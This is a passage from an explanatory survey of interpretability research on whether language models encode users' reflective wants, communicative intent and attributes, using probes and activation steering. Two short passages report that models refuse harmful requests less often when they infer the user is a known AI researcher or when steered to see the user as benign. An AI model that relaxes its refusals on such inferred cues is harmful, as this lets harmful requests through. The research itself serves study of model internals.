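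### Tests for a distinct representation

A probe can show that a hidden state varies with a label, but not that the state represents what the label stands for. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that failed on negated statements, apparently because they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms who reaches left for an object on the right. Their internal state contains as much information about the object as anyone else's, so information alone can't explain why they are wrong. Similarly, if a model represents Ruth's reflective want, there should be cases where it represents that want wrongly and gives her the wrong letter as a result.

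Four tests can help show whether a model represents the reflective want separately from the request. The most basic is whether a probe can decode the reflective want in conversations where the request conflicts with it, as in the 200 conversations above.

The hidden states should also differ between people who send the same message but would want different things on reflection. The difference has to come from earlier in the conversation, where Ruth might have mentioned that she has no savings, and Colin that he has signed a contract elsewhere. Neither should say outright how they will feel tomorrow, because the probe could then simply detect that statement.

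The probe's output should shift when the person's information or time to think changes. If the input includes a staff notice, unseen by Ruth, about her manager's move, her request and mood stay the same, but she is less likely to want, on reflection, to resign. If Ruth instead says she has been redrafting the letter calmly for six weeks, her reflective want should move towards her request. A representation of what she wants right now would not respond to either change in this way.

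Finally, altering the representation should alter the reply. Steering Ruth's conversation towards Colin's should make the assistant less likely to suggest waiting until morning. It should not change the assistant's answer to a question about what Ruth literally asked for, since that would mean the direction also affected the model's representation of her request.

A model could pass all four on resignation letters without representing anything general about reflection. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for beliefs, and uniformity is the relevant one here. If a direction found with letters also works for large purchases and crash diets, the model probably encodes reflective wants the same way across subjects. If it doesn't, the model may have only separate patterns for each subject.

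### Already encoded or computed when asked

A capable model can usually give a sensible answer when asked "What will Ruth want in the morning?" This shows that it can simulate her reflection when prompted, but not that its hidden states already contained the answer when she finished typing. An assistant that only writes the letter may never compute the answer.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found this kind of delayed computation for beliefs. In each story, two characters each filled a container with a drink, and the model had to say what one of them believed a container held. The researchers copied hidden states from one story into the model's processing of another to see how the answer changed. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying the state at the last position from after layer 56 carried over the other story's drink, turning "coffee"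 into "tea". Copying it from layers 34 to 52 instead turned "coffee" into "beer", the other drink in the story the model was processing. So at those middle layers, the state held only a reference to where the answer could be found, such as "the first drink".

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model stores information while it reads the story and combines it when the question arrives. They note that the story comes before the question, so working out every possible answer in advance would make little sense. The experiments used 80 simple stories for which the model answered the questions correctly, and beliefs about drinks are much easier to work out than reflective wants. But the same process is plausible for Ruth's message. By the end of it, the model may have encoded her anger, the hour and her lack of savings without combining them into anything about the morning.

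To tell these apart, a researcher can fit one probe at the end of Ruth's message and another after a question about what she will want. If only the second succeeds, the model computes the reflective want on request. If the first succeeds, the model may already encode the want, or the probe may be combining separate pieces of information to infer it. Swapping hidden states helps distinguish these two explanations. If copying the state from the end of Colin's message into Ruth's conversation makes the assistant treat her as someone who will stand by the letter, then the model was using information in that state beyond what the probe had put together itself.

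### Rival explanations

A probe that appears to track reflective wants may be tracking the stated request, as the thousand conversations show. It may also be tracking *predicted approval*, which is how much a person will like a reply. Post-training reinforces the replies that people prefer, so the hidden states could well contain this information. Ruth would probably love the angry letter at midnight. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that replies with similar hidden states in the deep layers tend to get similar reward scores, and concludes that the states capture human preferences.

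Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, found a much weaker signal in a small model. Given two replies, a linear probe picked the one a person had preferred 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for always picking the longer reply. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% for a more complex classifier, but the test always presented the preferred reply first, and the classifier had learned to favour the first reply. Its accuracy fell to 64.7% when each pair was scored in both orders. The result comes from one model family and one dataset, so larger models may encode approval more clearly. To rule out approval as the explanation, a test of reflective wants should pair people who would give the angry letter the same rating tonight but different ratings tomorrow.

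Another possibility is that the probe has found *a norm about people in general*. Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) give an early example in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*. They used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. The test items were pairs of short scenarios, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts the gums, and the task was to say which is more pleasant. They found the single direction along which the comparisons varied most, and used the labels only to determine which end was pleasant. That direction gave the right answer 73.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large, an older language model, after training on the whole benchmark.

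This suggests that models can learn information about what people find pleasant from text. But the labels followed the judgement of a "typical person from the US", and the benchmark's paper, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), describes the target as how much people generally like different states of the world. Nothing in a toothbrush scenario varies from person to person, so the result is not evidence of what Ruth in particular would want. A later version, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Gleave, 2024), found that accuracy did not fall as models grew, as long as the classifier used enough directions.

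Later work on the same benchmark gives more reason for caution. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on its five parts, and in Llama-3.3-70B their accuracy ranged from 84% for utilitarianism to 95% for virtue. But the probes' predictions on paraphrased scenarios correlated only weakly with their predictions on the originals. Steering along the probes' directions changed the model's preference between options A and B without making its ethical judgements more accurate. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral categories, such as care and loyalty, and found largely independent directions with a common component. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts (unrelated directions score about 0).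 A probe for reflective wants could pick up a similar common component, which would reflect what people generally think well of.

Models' behaviour also suggests that they lean on what is typical. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models had to infer users' preferences from conversation histories. They were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted a stereotype and 33.0% when it went against one. Some use of general knowledge is unavoidable, so the test is whether a model's prediction changes when Ruth has said something that sets her apart, such as that she has twice resigned like this before and was glad both times.

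The remaining explanation is that the probe detects the model's own preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, scored how strongly each model favoured each task, and trained a probe for each model to predict the scores. On topics missing from the training data, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.83 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.87 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Both probes did better than one trained on embeddings of the task text.

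To test whether the probe tracked how much the model favoured a task or merely what kind of task it was, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed the character the model was playing. On Gemma, the probe's scores for harmful tasks were 4.52 points below those for harmless ones under the default Assistant, but 1.15 points above them under an evil character. The embedding probe's scores didn't reverse. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a subject. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma. Steering towards one task and away from the other moved Gemma's probability of choosing the favoured task from about 1% to about 99% across the range of steering strengths, while steering in a random direction had no effect.

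The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where the same steering methods had no comparable effect and the evil character narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks without reversing it. In an earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, steering with a direction from layer 31 moved Gemma's choices by only about 17%. The later study found the strongest effect at layer 23. A failure to steer may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong layer or method.

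These preferences are hard to rule out as an alternative explanation because a well-trained assistant's preferences should often coincide with its users' reflective wants. An assistant that cares about Ruth would rather write the letter she will stand by, so a probe could distinguish Ruth from Colin by detecting which letter the assistant would rather write. One way to separate the two explanations is to change the assistant's character. If a prompt makes the assistant reckless, its preference about the letter should change, but what Ruth would want in the morning stays the same.

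### Ruth and Colin as a matched pair

An experiment on reflective wants can combine these checks. Participants describe a real situation to an assistant and then choose a request from a fixed list, so that many of them send identical final messages. That night they see and rate a draft reply, but cannot send it. The next day, researchers give them a standard set of relevant facts and ask whether they want it sent. The experiment therefore defines reflection as waiting one night and receiving those facts. Participants' answers are better labels than a researcher's guesses, which would build in assumptions about what people generally regret.

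The researchers then pair participants, such as Ruth and Colin, who sent the same message and gave the same rating that night but wanted opposite things the next day. Colin's case is especially useful because his letter may still harm him, so a probe that tracks what is good for people should score him lower than one that tracks what he would endorse.

For each conversation, the researchers record the hidden state just before the assistant replies, in both the base and instruction-tuned models. They fit the probe on some pairs and test it on others that involve new people, wordings and subjects. The probe gets one point for each pair in which it gives the higher score to the person who still wants to send the message, and half a point for a tie. With 200 test pairs, guessing would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of repetitions.

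A classifier that only counts words could still succeed if "signed contract" always went with standing by a request. The researchers can prevent this by testing the same pair of situations with two requests that the situations affect in opposite ways. For example, having a job elsewhere makes someone more likely to stand by a blunt resignation letter, and less likely to stand by a promise to stay for two more years. If each pair of situations appears equally often with both requests, a classifier that adds up word weights will favour the same situation every time and get half the pairs right. A probe can do better only if the hidden state reflects how the situation bears on the request.

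Further changes to the input help to separate the explanations, since each predicts a different pattern in the probe's score.

| What the probe tracks | Colin's history replaces Ruth's | The input adds a notice, unseen by Ruth, that her manager is leaving | A prompt makes the assistant reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated request | no change | no change | no change |
| Predicted approval of the angry letter tonight | no change | no change | no change |
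| A norm about people who send this message | no change | no change | no change |
| The model's own preference | may rise | may fall | rises |
| Reflective want | rises | falls | no change |

Changing the character may affect hidden states in other ways, so the last column needs a comparison with a prompt for an unrelated character. The researchers would then steer the model along the probe's direction and along random directions, and have people judge the replies without knowing which direction was used. If the probe shows the pattern in the bottom row and steering changes whether the assistant suggests waiting, the model has information about Ruth's reflective want and uses it. If the probe works only after a question about the morning, the model can compute what she would want but had not done so when it began to reply.

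## Whether models encode what a message is meant to get

Communicative intent is easier to study than a reflective want, because a researcher can choose the sender's intent before writing the message. Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, did this in *They Infer What You Meant*, published in July 2026. The study starts from a common failure, in which someone shows an assistant a finished project, hoping for appreciation, and gets a critique of the code. Kwon argues that the model's hidden states contain information about what the person wanted, but that this information has too little effect on the reply. The alternative explanation is that the model never inferred what the person wanted.

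### Identical endings, different intents

In Kwon's main set of messages, the sender has just finished something. Half of the senders want it *recognised*, meaning acknowledged or celebrated, and half want it *evaluated*, meaning criticised. Each message opens with words that convey the intent and ends with words that don't, such as "Okay, here it is", the name of the object and "It works now." Kwon wrote eight openings for each intent and combined them with sixty objects. Messages about the same object end identically whichever intent they convey, so a probe that reads the hidden state at the last token can identify the intent only if the model has carried information forward from the opening.

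A probe could still do this by learning particular openings. Kwon therefore trained it on seven of the eight pairs of openings and tested it on the remaining pair, repeating this for each pair. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, the probe's accuracy was 1.00, compared with 0.48 for word counts, which is about chance. Five other models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families gave the same result. Probes did nearly as well on base models, which suggests that learning to predict text is enough to produce this information, as one would expect from Andreas's argument.

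Holding out openings matters a great deal. When Kwon deliberately skipped this step and used openings with distinctive vocabulary, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer, including layer 6, where it could have been detecting little more than the words themselves. But the stricter test still uses only eight openings per intent, all by one author, and the sixty objects add little variety because the object has no bearing on what the sender wants. Beating a word count also doesn't prove much, because a word count treats "critique" and "pick apart" as unrelated, while any system that encodes word meanings will connect them. The result therefore shows that the hidden state contains the gist of the opening, but not necessarily a separate representation of the sender's aim.

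In these messages, the opening more or less states what the sender wants, so the request and the communicative intent coincide. Kwon partly addressed this by having both groups make an explicit request, either for blunt criticism or for the assistant to celebrate with them without offering notes. Probes on four models reached between 0.96 and 1.00 at their best layers, compared with 0.69 for word counts. The probes were therefore detecting more than the presence of a request, but they could have been reading what the message requested.

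Messages that only imply the intent are a better test. In one of Kwon's hand-written examples, the sender reports having run a first 5k without stopping. The message makes no request, but most people would take it as an invitation to say well done. On a set of messages with implied intent, probes scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts. Kwon also separated the intent from the warm tone that tends to go with it. These results are the study's best evidence that models encode something about communicative intent beyond the stated request, because the messages contain no request. However, word counts also beat chance, so wording accounts for some of the probes' success.

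### Encoding an intent without acting on it

Kwon next had the six models reply to sixty messages whose senders wanted recognition. A reply counted as honouring the intent if it acknowledged the achievement without offering feedback, criticism or help. Kwon then used the probe's weights to steer each model towards "recognise".

| Model | Intent honoured by default | Intent honoured with steering |
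|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The first three models often gave feedback the sender didn't want, even though a probe could decode the intent perfectly. The other three mostly followed the intent without steering, so steering had little to improve. Size doesn't explain the difference, as Phi-3.5-mini is among the smallest of the six and did best. Using a criterion fixed in advance, Kwon also looked for an explanation in the geometry of the hidden states but found none.

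The steered scores for four of the models may be too favourable, because Kwon chose which layer to steer based on the same messages that produced the scores. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon also chose the layer on some messages and tested it on others. In that test, honouring still rose from 0.70 to 1.00 for Qwen and from 0.53 to 0.87 for Llama.

The size of the gap also depends on how one scores a reply. Kwon's main measure was based on words that offer feedback, and by that measure Qwen2.5-7B honoured the intent 60% of the time by default. The figure was 90% by a second measure, which compared each reply's overall meaning with examples of feedback and acknowledgement. The results differed mainly for replies that congratulated the sender warmly and then added a few tips. Kwon reasonably counts these as failures, since the sender wanted no tips, but they are milder than going straight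 to criticism.

The failures help rule out the possibility that the probe detects what the model is about to do instead of what the sender wants. Models do encode their own next steps. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model lists of small programming tasks and looked for information about which task it would do next. Using the output of 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier positions to the current one, they could correctly describe that task over 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began it. When they copied this output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model carried out the same task in C++ in up to 96% of cases. An assistant's hidden state before it replies could likewise contain a plan to give feedback. But if Kwon's probe had been detecting such a plan, it would have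 been wrong whenever a model gave feedback to someone who wanted recognition, and it was right in those cases too.

The sender's intent, or something correlated with it, clearly affected the three models' replies, but not enough. They offered feedback to 35% to 43% of senders who wanted recognition, and to 68% to 80% of those who asked for criticism. Kwon's claim that the models "discard" the intent is therefore too strong.

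Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example of how information can reach a model's output without changing its choice. In the example, a model scores two answers and picks the one with the higher score. The first answer always scores 0. The second scores −1 if it is correct and −2 if it isn't. The model always picks the first answer, so it is wrong whenever the second is correct, yet anyone who saw the scores could always tell which answer was correct. A probe that succeeds where the model fails therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the information, because other factors may have outweighed it.

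They also tested this on a small model, Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall which of several tasks a text had assigned to a named item. Late in training, on the 193 questions the model got wrong, they found no sign that its final hidden state contained more information about the right answer than its scores for the possible answers did. The experiment was small and didn't involve anyone's intent. It is relevant to Kwon's study because a model trained to give useful feedback might represent that a sender wants applause but still score a helpful suggestion slightly higher.

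Researchers have found similar gaps in other settings. In *Interpretability without actionability*, a 2026 study of medical triage, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures ranking and the second depends on how readily the model flags a hazard. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a different kind of gap. A probe on a Gemma model could detect whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites more examples from several fields. Kwon's three models are unusual mainly because steering closed the gap.

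### Where steering begins to work

Kwon repeated the probing and steering at different depths. Without steering, Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish for recognition 65% of the time. Steering at layer 24 of 36 gave a rate of 67%, even though the probe's accuracy there was already 1.00. Steering at layer 28 raised the rate to 100%. The model's tendency to open with an acknowledgement, such as "Congratulations", also jumped at layer 28. Kwon measured this by applying the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers, to see which words they already made likely.

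Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern less abruptly. Its probe reached 0.99 by layer 10, where steering had an uncertain effect, and steering clearly worked from layer 14 onwards. So in both models, a probe could read the intent at an earlier layer than the one where steering reliably changed the reply. Kwon admits that this order is common even for information that a model uses properly, so it is consistent with a model failing to act on an intent but doesn't establish that this happens. Kwon also switched off late attention heads one at a time to see whether a single component was responsible. At best, this gained one more honoured intent out of sixteen, as did switching off an early head chosen for comparison.

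An explicit prompt about the sender's intent raised honouring on Qwen2.5-3B from 65% to 93%, nearly as high as steering did, but a vaguer prompt to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model treats a general instruction to attend to the person as permission to help. The drop is from 39 successes to 27 out of sixty messages, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly, so its exact size is uncertain. It also comes from one small model. Still, telling the model to think about what the person wanted appears in this case to have made it use what it encodes about them less well, which a developer might not expect.

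### What the steering changes

Random directions are an important control because Kwon's steering was strong. On Qwen2.5-3B, the added vector was as long as an average hidden state at that layer. Half that strength raised honouring to only 82%, and 1.5 times that strength made the replies incoherent.

To check whether the learned direction mattered, Kwon steered replies to 24 messages both ways along it and compared how many offered feedback. On Qwen2.5-3B, 17 replies offered feedback when steered towards "evaluate" and 3 when steered towards "recognise", a difference of 14. The largest difference from 48 random directions of the same length was 13. On Qwen2.5-7B, the learned direction made a difference of 16 and the largest random difference was 15, so the learned direction narrowly beat every random one on both models.

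The effect on Qwen2.5-3B also weakened in longer replies. With a limit of 45 tokens, 3 of the 24 replies steered towards "recognise" contained feedback. With a limit of 100 tokens, 17 did, because the model congratulated the sender first and then went back to giving advice. The difference between the two steering directions shrank to 4, well within the range that random directions produced. In Qwen2.5-7B's longer replies, the difference was 14 and stayed the same after Kwon removed each reply's first sentence, so steering affected more than the opening words on that model at least.

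Steering towards "recognise" also suppressed feedback that senders had explicitly requested. On the two Qwen models, the share of these senders who received feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 68% to 42%. Kwon's interpretation is that steering changes the intent the model has encoded, and that the changed intent overrides the request. A simpler interpretation, that steering just makes the model less likely to give feedback, predicts the same fall.

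Kwon prefers the first interpretation because the steering direction was almost at right angles to a second direction, fitted to whether replies contained feedback. The cosine similarity between them was 0.09 to 0.13, while random directions reached up to 0.09. This is weak support, since the second direction was noisy, as Kwon acknowledges, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the angle between a probe's direction and a steering direction need not reflect how closely they are related. A more direct test would be to steer the model and then ask it what the sender wanted. If the direction encodes intent, the answer should change along with the reply.

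Two further contrasts bear more directly on whether Ruth wants a letter or wants to be heard. One is between venting and wanting a solution. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) describes venting as seeking emotional release and acknowledgement, and advice-seeking as more controlled and directed at a solution. On Kwon's messages, probes scored 1.00 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B, and steering raised how often Qwen's replies respected the wish to vent from 70% to 98%. But the senders stated their intent explicitly, and a word-count baseline scored 0.79. Kwon points out that nobody can ask to vent without using words about venting.

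The other contrast is between wanting *support* with a difficulty and wanting *help* to solve it, when only the surrounding context implies which the person wants. Probes on the six models scored between 0.71 and 0.86, against 0.57 for word counts. All six models offered unrequested solutions somewhat more often to people who wanted help, so the context did affect their replies. But steering failed its control, because the learned direction produced differences of 6 and 11 on the two models tested, while the best random directions produced 19 and 16. There is therefore no good evidence that models act on the information the probe found here. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which studies how models' beliefs affect their moves in games, discusses a possible reason for such failures. The probe may capture only part of a representation that is spread more widely, in which case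 steering along the probe's direction would miss the rest.

### Good probes and good steering directions

Kwon reports that steering worked with the probe's weights but not with the *mean difference* between the hidden states for the two intents. With the mean difference, steering towards "evaluate" did not produce more feedback than steering towards "recognise", which was a basic check. Later in 2026, Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the best steering directions lie close to the mean difference.

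An accurate probe may still steer a model badly. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Between the "recognise" and "evaluate" messages, the first number differs by 2 on average and the second by 1. Within each group, the first has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. The best probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4. The second number gets eight times the weight because it distinguishes the groups more reliably. Adding these weights to a hidden state therefore changes mostly the second number. If the model's later layers respond mainly to the first, the change will have little effect, even if the probe is accurate.

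Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ measures how hidden states vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula corrects for that variation, as the probe in the example does, but the correction fades as $\lambda$ grows, until only the mean difference remains. To compare the directions fairly, they measured each one's steering effect at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

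They tested truthfulness and sentiment on a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. In all six combinations of concept and model, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. When they also varied the layer, this held in 59 of 60 combinations. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did better than either. That advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

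Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Kwon took the mean difference from the layer where the probe was most accurate, but took the successful probe weights from a later layer. On Qwen2.5-3B, even the probe's weights did almost nothing at layer 24, so the mean difference may have failed because of where Kwon applied it. Kwon also steered much more strongly than Sadeghi and Becker, whose main comparison on Llama and Qwen used about the strength at which the mean difference adds a tenth of the hidden state's length. Sadeghi and Becker's formula also doesn't cover probes trained the way Kwon's were, which can learn a different direction when there are few examples.

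The two kinds of direction don't always differ much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that they were nearly identical for compassion, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 on two models. The similarity was lower for honesty on Qwen, at 0.80, where the two groups of hidden states overlapped more. Kwon's finding that only the probe's weights steer may therefore be specific to the intent, layers or strength tested, and it doesn't support a general rule.

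*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a useful control for such disputes: optimising a direction directly for the desired behaviour. If that direction has no effect at a given layer, steering of this kind probably can't work there. If it does have an effect, the earlier direction was a poor choice. This control would be worth trying on Kwon's support-or-help contrast, because the probe found information there that steering couldn't use.

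### Replications and newer models

No one appears to have replicated Kwon's study independently. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite it, but they measure a model's recall of assigned tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence of encoded goals in a larger model, but those goals were steps in the model's own work, which the prompt had spelled out. The six models in Kwon's main experiments have at most about 14 billion parameters and are well behind the best current systems. Kwon also ran a few of the tests on Qwen2.5-32B, where a probe scored 0.99 on stated intent and 0.93 on implied intent. That model honoured the wish for recognition 78% of the time by default, so its larger size did not fully remove the problem.

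The messages are also artificial, although Kwon checked whether the results held for 23 more natural ones, written by hand. The original probe classified all 23 correctly, and steering raised honouring from 62% to 100%. Kwon wrote these messages too, and calls the check a "smoke test", one that could only have exposed an obvious dependence on the templates.

Newer models still have trouble with what people leave implicit. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reworded requests to email assistants in different styles and dialects. The three models tested had two systems in common, and making requests less direct lowered performance in all six combinations of model and system. The drop was statistically significant in five of them. GPT-5.6 Terra performed best on the original requests but was sensitive to more of the rewordings than GPT-5.4 mini or Kimi K2.6. These are tests of behaviour, so they can't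 distinguish a model that misses the intent from one that encodes it and fails to act on it. They also concern indirect requests, whereas many of Kwon's senders want something they haven't requested at all.

In all of Kwon's messages, the sender would readily admit to the intent. Someone who shows off a finished program in the hope of praise would say, if asked, that they didn't want criticism just then. But if the program exposed its users' passwords, the sender, once they knew, would want the assistant to have mentioned it before anyone installed the program. Kwon accepts that a warm reader might rightly add a gentle note, but the honouring score measures only whether a reply follows the intent. The messages include no case in which the sender would want something different after learning more, so a perfect score on them would not show whether a model encodes reflective wants.

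## Whether models encode what a user is looking for, and where they misjudge it

In Kwon's study, there was always a right answer to what the sender wanted. In ordinary use, an assistant has only the conversation as evidence, so what it encodes about the person's aims may be wrong. Researchers call what a language model encodes about the person it is talking to its *user model*. The first studies of user models looked for facts about the user, such as age and wealth. More recent studies also look for the user's aims, and one suggests that models often misjudge them.

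### From who the user is to what the user is after

In an early demonstration, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted information about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of a prominent open-source chatbot, and designed a dashboard to display it alongside the chat. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues later found directions for the same four attributes in several open-weight chatbots. Their analysis suggests that these directions help determine the chatbots' replies, and steering along them changed both the style and the content of the replies.

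The group knew that such probes can mislead. In slides for a talk, Viegas (2024) gives the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe for socioeconomic status predicts that this user is wealthy, but it may be responding only to the name of an expensive car. Viegas asks whether a probe captures attributes of users or only attributes of their words.

In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, an organisation that studies the internals of AI models, widened the range of attributes to 80, including employment and marital status. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes the data and how they trained a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions about what Llama-3.1-8B was assuming about its user. An encoder reduces Llama's hidden state at each token to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned "concepts", and the decoder answers from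 those, without direct access to the hidden states.

In one of their examples, a system message (text an assistant's operator places before the conversation) identifies the user as a woman, and the user then asks what might help with brain fog. The decoder receives concepts only from the question, which doesn't mention gender, yet the active concepts include one for female nouns and pronouns, so Llama had carried the information forward from the system message. Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on 78 attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age. With enough training text, it did about as well as an earlier design that reads the hidden states without this compression.

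The Transluce researchers got their labels by having the model answer several questions about each user, and kept only the dialogues in which its answers consistently fitted the attribute. The labels therefore describe the model's assumptions about the user, which may be wrong. These are the right labels for a study of user models, but a decoder can score perfectly on them by reproducing the model's mistakes.

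Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher. The size of the effect varies by model and by individual.

Age, gender and profession may be evidence of what a person wants, but they are not wants themselves. A model that encoded Ruth's savings would have information relevant to whether she will regret resigning. It could still encode all 80 attributes without encoding whether she hopes for a letter, for sympathy or for someone to talk her out of it.

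### A user in 128 numbers

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) covers 13 user attributes, including some that come closer to wants. Five are demographic. The other eight include the user's emotional state, trust in AI and general intent (benign or adversarial), and whether the user is trying to find the truth, confirm an existing view or persuade. The method tests whether a short list of numbers can carry what a model assumes about a user from one copy of the model to another.

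They first give a model a conversation to read, then ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. They record the probability it gives to each answer, averaged over several wordings and option orders so that a bias toward option A does not distort the result. For Ruth's message, the model might give 0.2 to truth-seeking, 0.7 to confirmation-seeking and 0.1 to persuasion-seeking. This list of probabilities is called $b$.

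The model then reads the conversation again without any question. The researchers take the hidden state $h$ at the last position, which in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and multiply it by a matrix $A$ to get a much shorter list:

$$v = A h, \qquad v \in \mathbb{R}^{128}.$$

A second copy of the model receives only the multiple-choice question. It never sees the conversation. The researchers use another matrix, $B$, to write the 128 numbers into this copy's hidden state $h_S$:

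$$h_S' = h_S + B v.$$

The second copy now answers the question, giving probabilities $\hat b$. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$, and leaves the model itself unchanged, so as to reduce the difference between the two sets of answers:

$$D(b \,\|\, \hat b) = \sum_k b_k \ln \frac{b_k}{\hat b_k}.$$

The difference would be about 0.30 if the second copy had no information about Ruth and gave each answer a probability of one third, and zero if it gave the same probabilities as the original. The copy is not given the conversation, so anything it gets right about Ruth in particular must come from the 128 numbers.

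Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices on 50,000 texts from real conversations with assistants and from adversarial prompts, and tested them on 7,000 more. The compression lost little information. On Llama, linear probes on the 128 numbers identified the model's own most probable answer 77% of the time, compared with 80% for probes on the full hidden state and 41% for probes on random numbers.

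They also checked whether changing the numbers would change the answers. To turn "male" into "female", for example, they took the average list for users the model classified as female, subtracted the average for users it classified as male, and wrote the result into the model through $B$. They tested 86 such changes on 50 conversations each. The table shows how often the model's answer flipped, with each method at its most effective strength.

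| Model | Steering with the 128 numbers | Steering with raw hidden states | Random steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Steering with the raw hidden states has far less effect on Llama than steering with the 128 numbers, even though the numbers are computed from those states and so can't contain more information about the user. The difference comes from training $B$. When the researchers kept the 128 numbers but replaced $B$ with a random matrix of the same kind, the random matrix did worse than the trained one in 85 of the 86 changes on Llama.

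The intervention is much less precise than it looks from the 78% alone. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute on Llama, the answers about the 12 other attributes flipped 37% of the time on average. Using raw hidden states flipped even the target attribute less often than that. Some attributes were also barely distinct from each other. The directions from adversarial to benign, from sceptical to trusting, from low to high tolerance of errors, and from hostile to conversational were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. A researcher who found one of these directions might think it encoded a particular fact about the user, when it mostly encodes whether the user seems friendly or hostile. Similarly, a direction that seems to encode what Ruth would want on reflection might, for instance, encode little more than how upset she sounds.

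Flipping the model's multiple-choice answer about the user is also a limited test, because the two matrices were trained to control that answer. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested ordinary replies too, and found that the model was less likely to refuse the same harmful request when they made the user seem more benign to it.

It is unclear whether the model has worked out its answers by the end of the conversation. The second copy receives the question, so the 128 numbers might contain only details such as Ruth's anger and the hour, which the copy then combines into an answer, much as Prakash and colleagues' models did with characters' beliefs.

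### Stated and unstated attributes

Many studies simulate users by having them declare something about themselves. To test how well this works, Holmov and colleagues wrote four declarations, such as "I don't really trust AI answers", for each possible value of each attribute and placed them in front of 100 ordinary tasks. They then trained probes on the resulting hidden states and tested them on natural conversations, in which users seldom describe themselves.

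They scored the probes by *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. On Llama, probes trained on declarations scored 0.99 on further declarations but 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Scores fell by a similar amount on the other two models, from 0.98 to 0.39 on one and from 0.98 to 0.40 on the other. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred much better, scoring 0.70 on other natural conversations and 0.72 on declarations.

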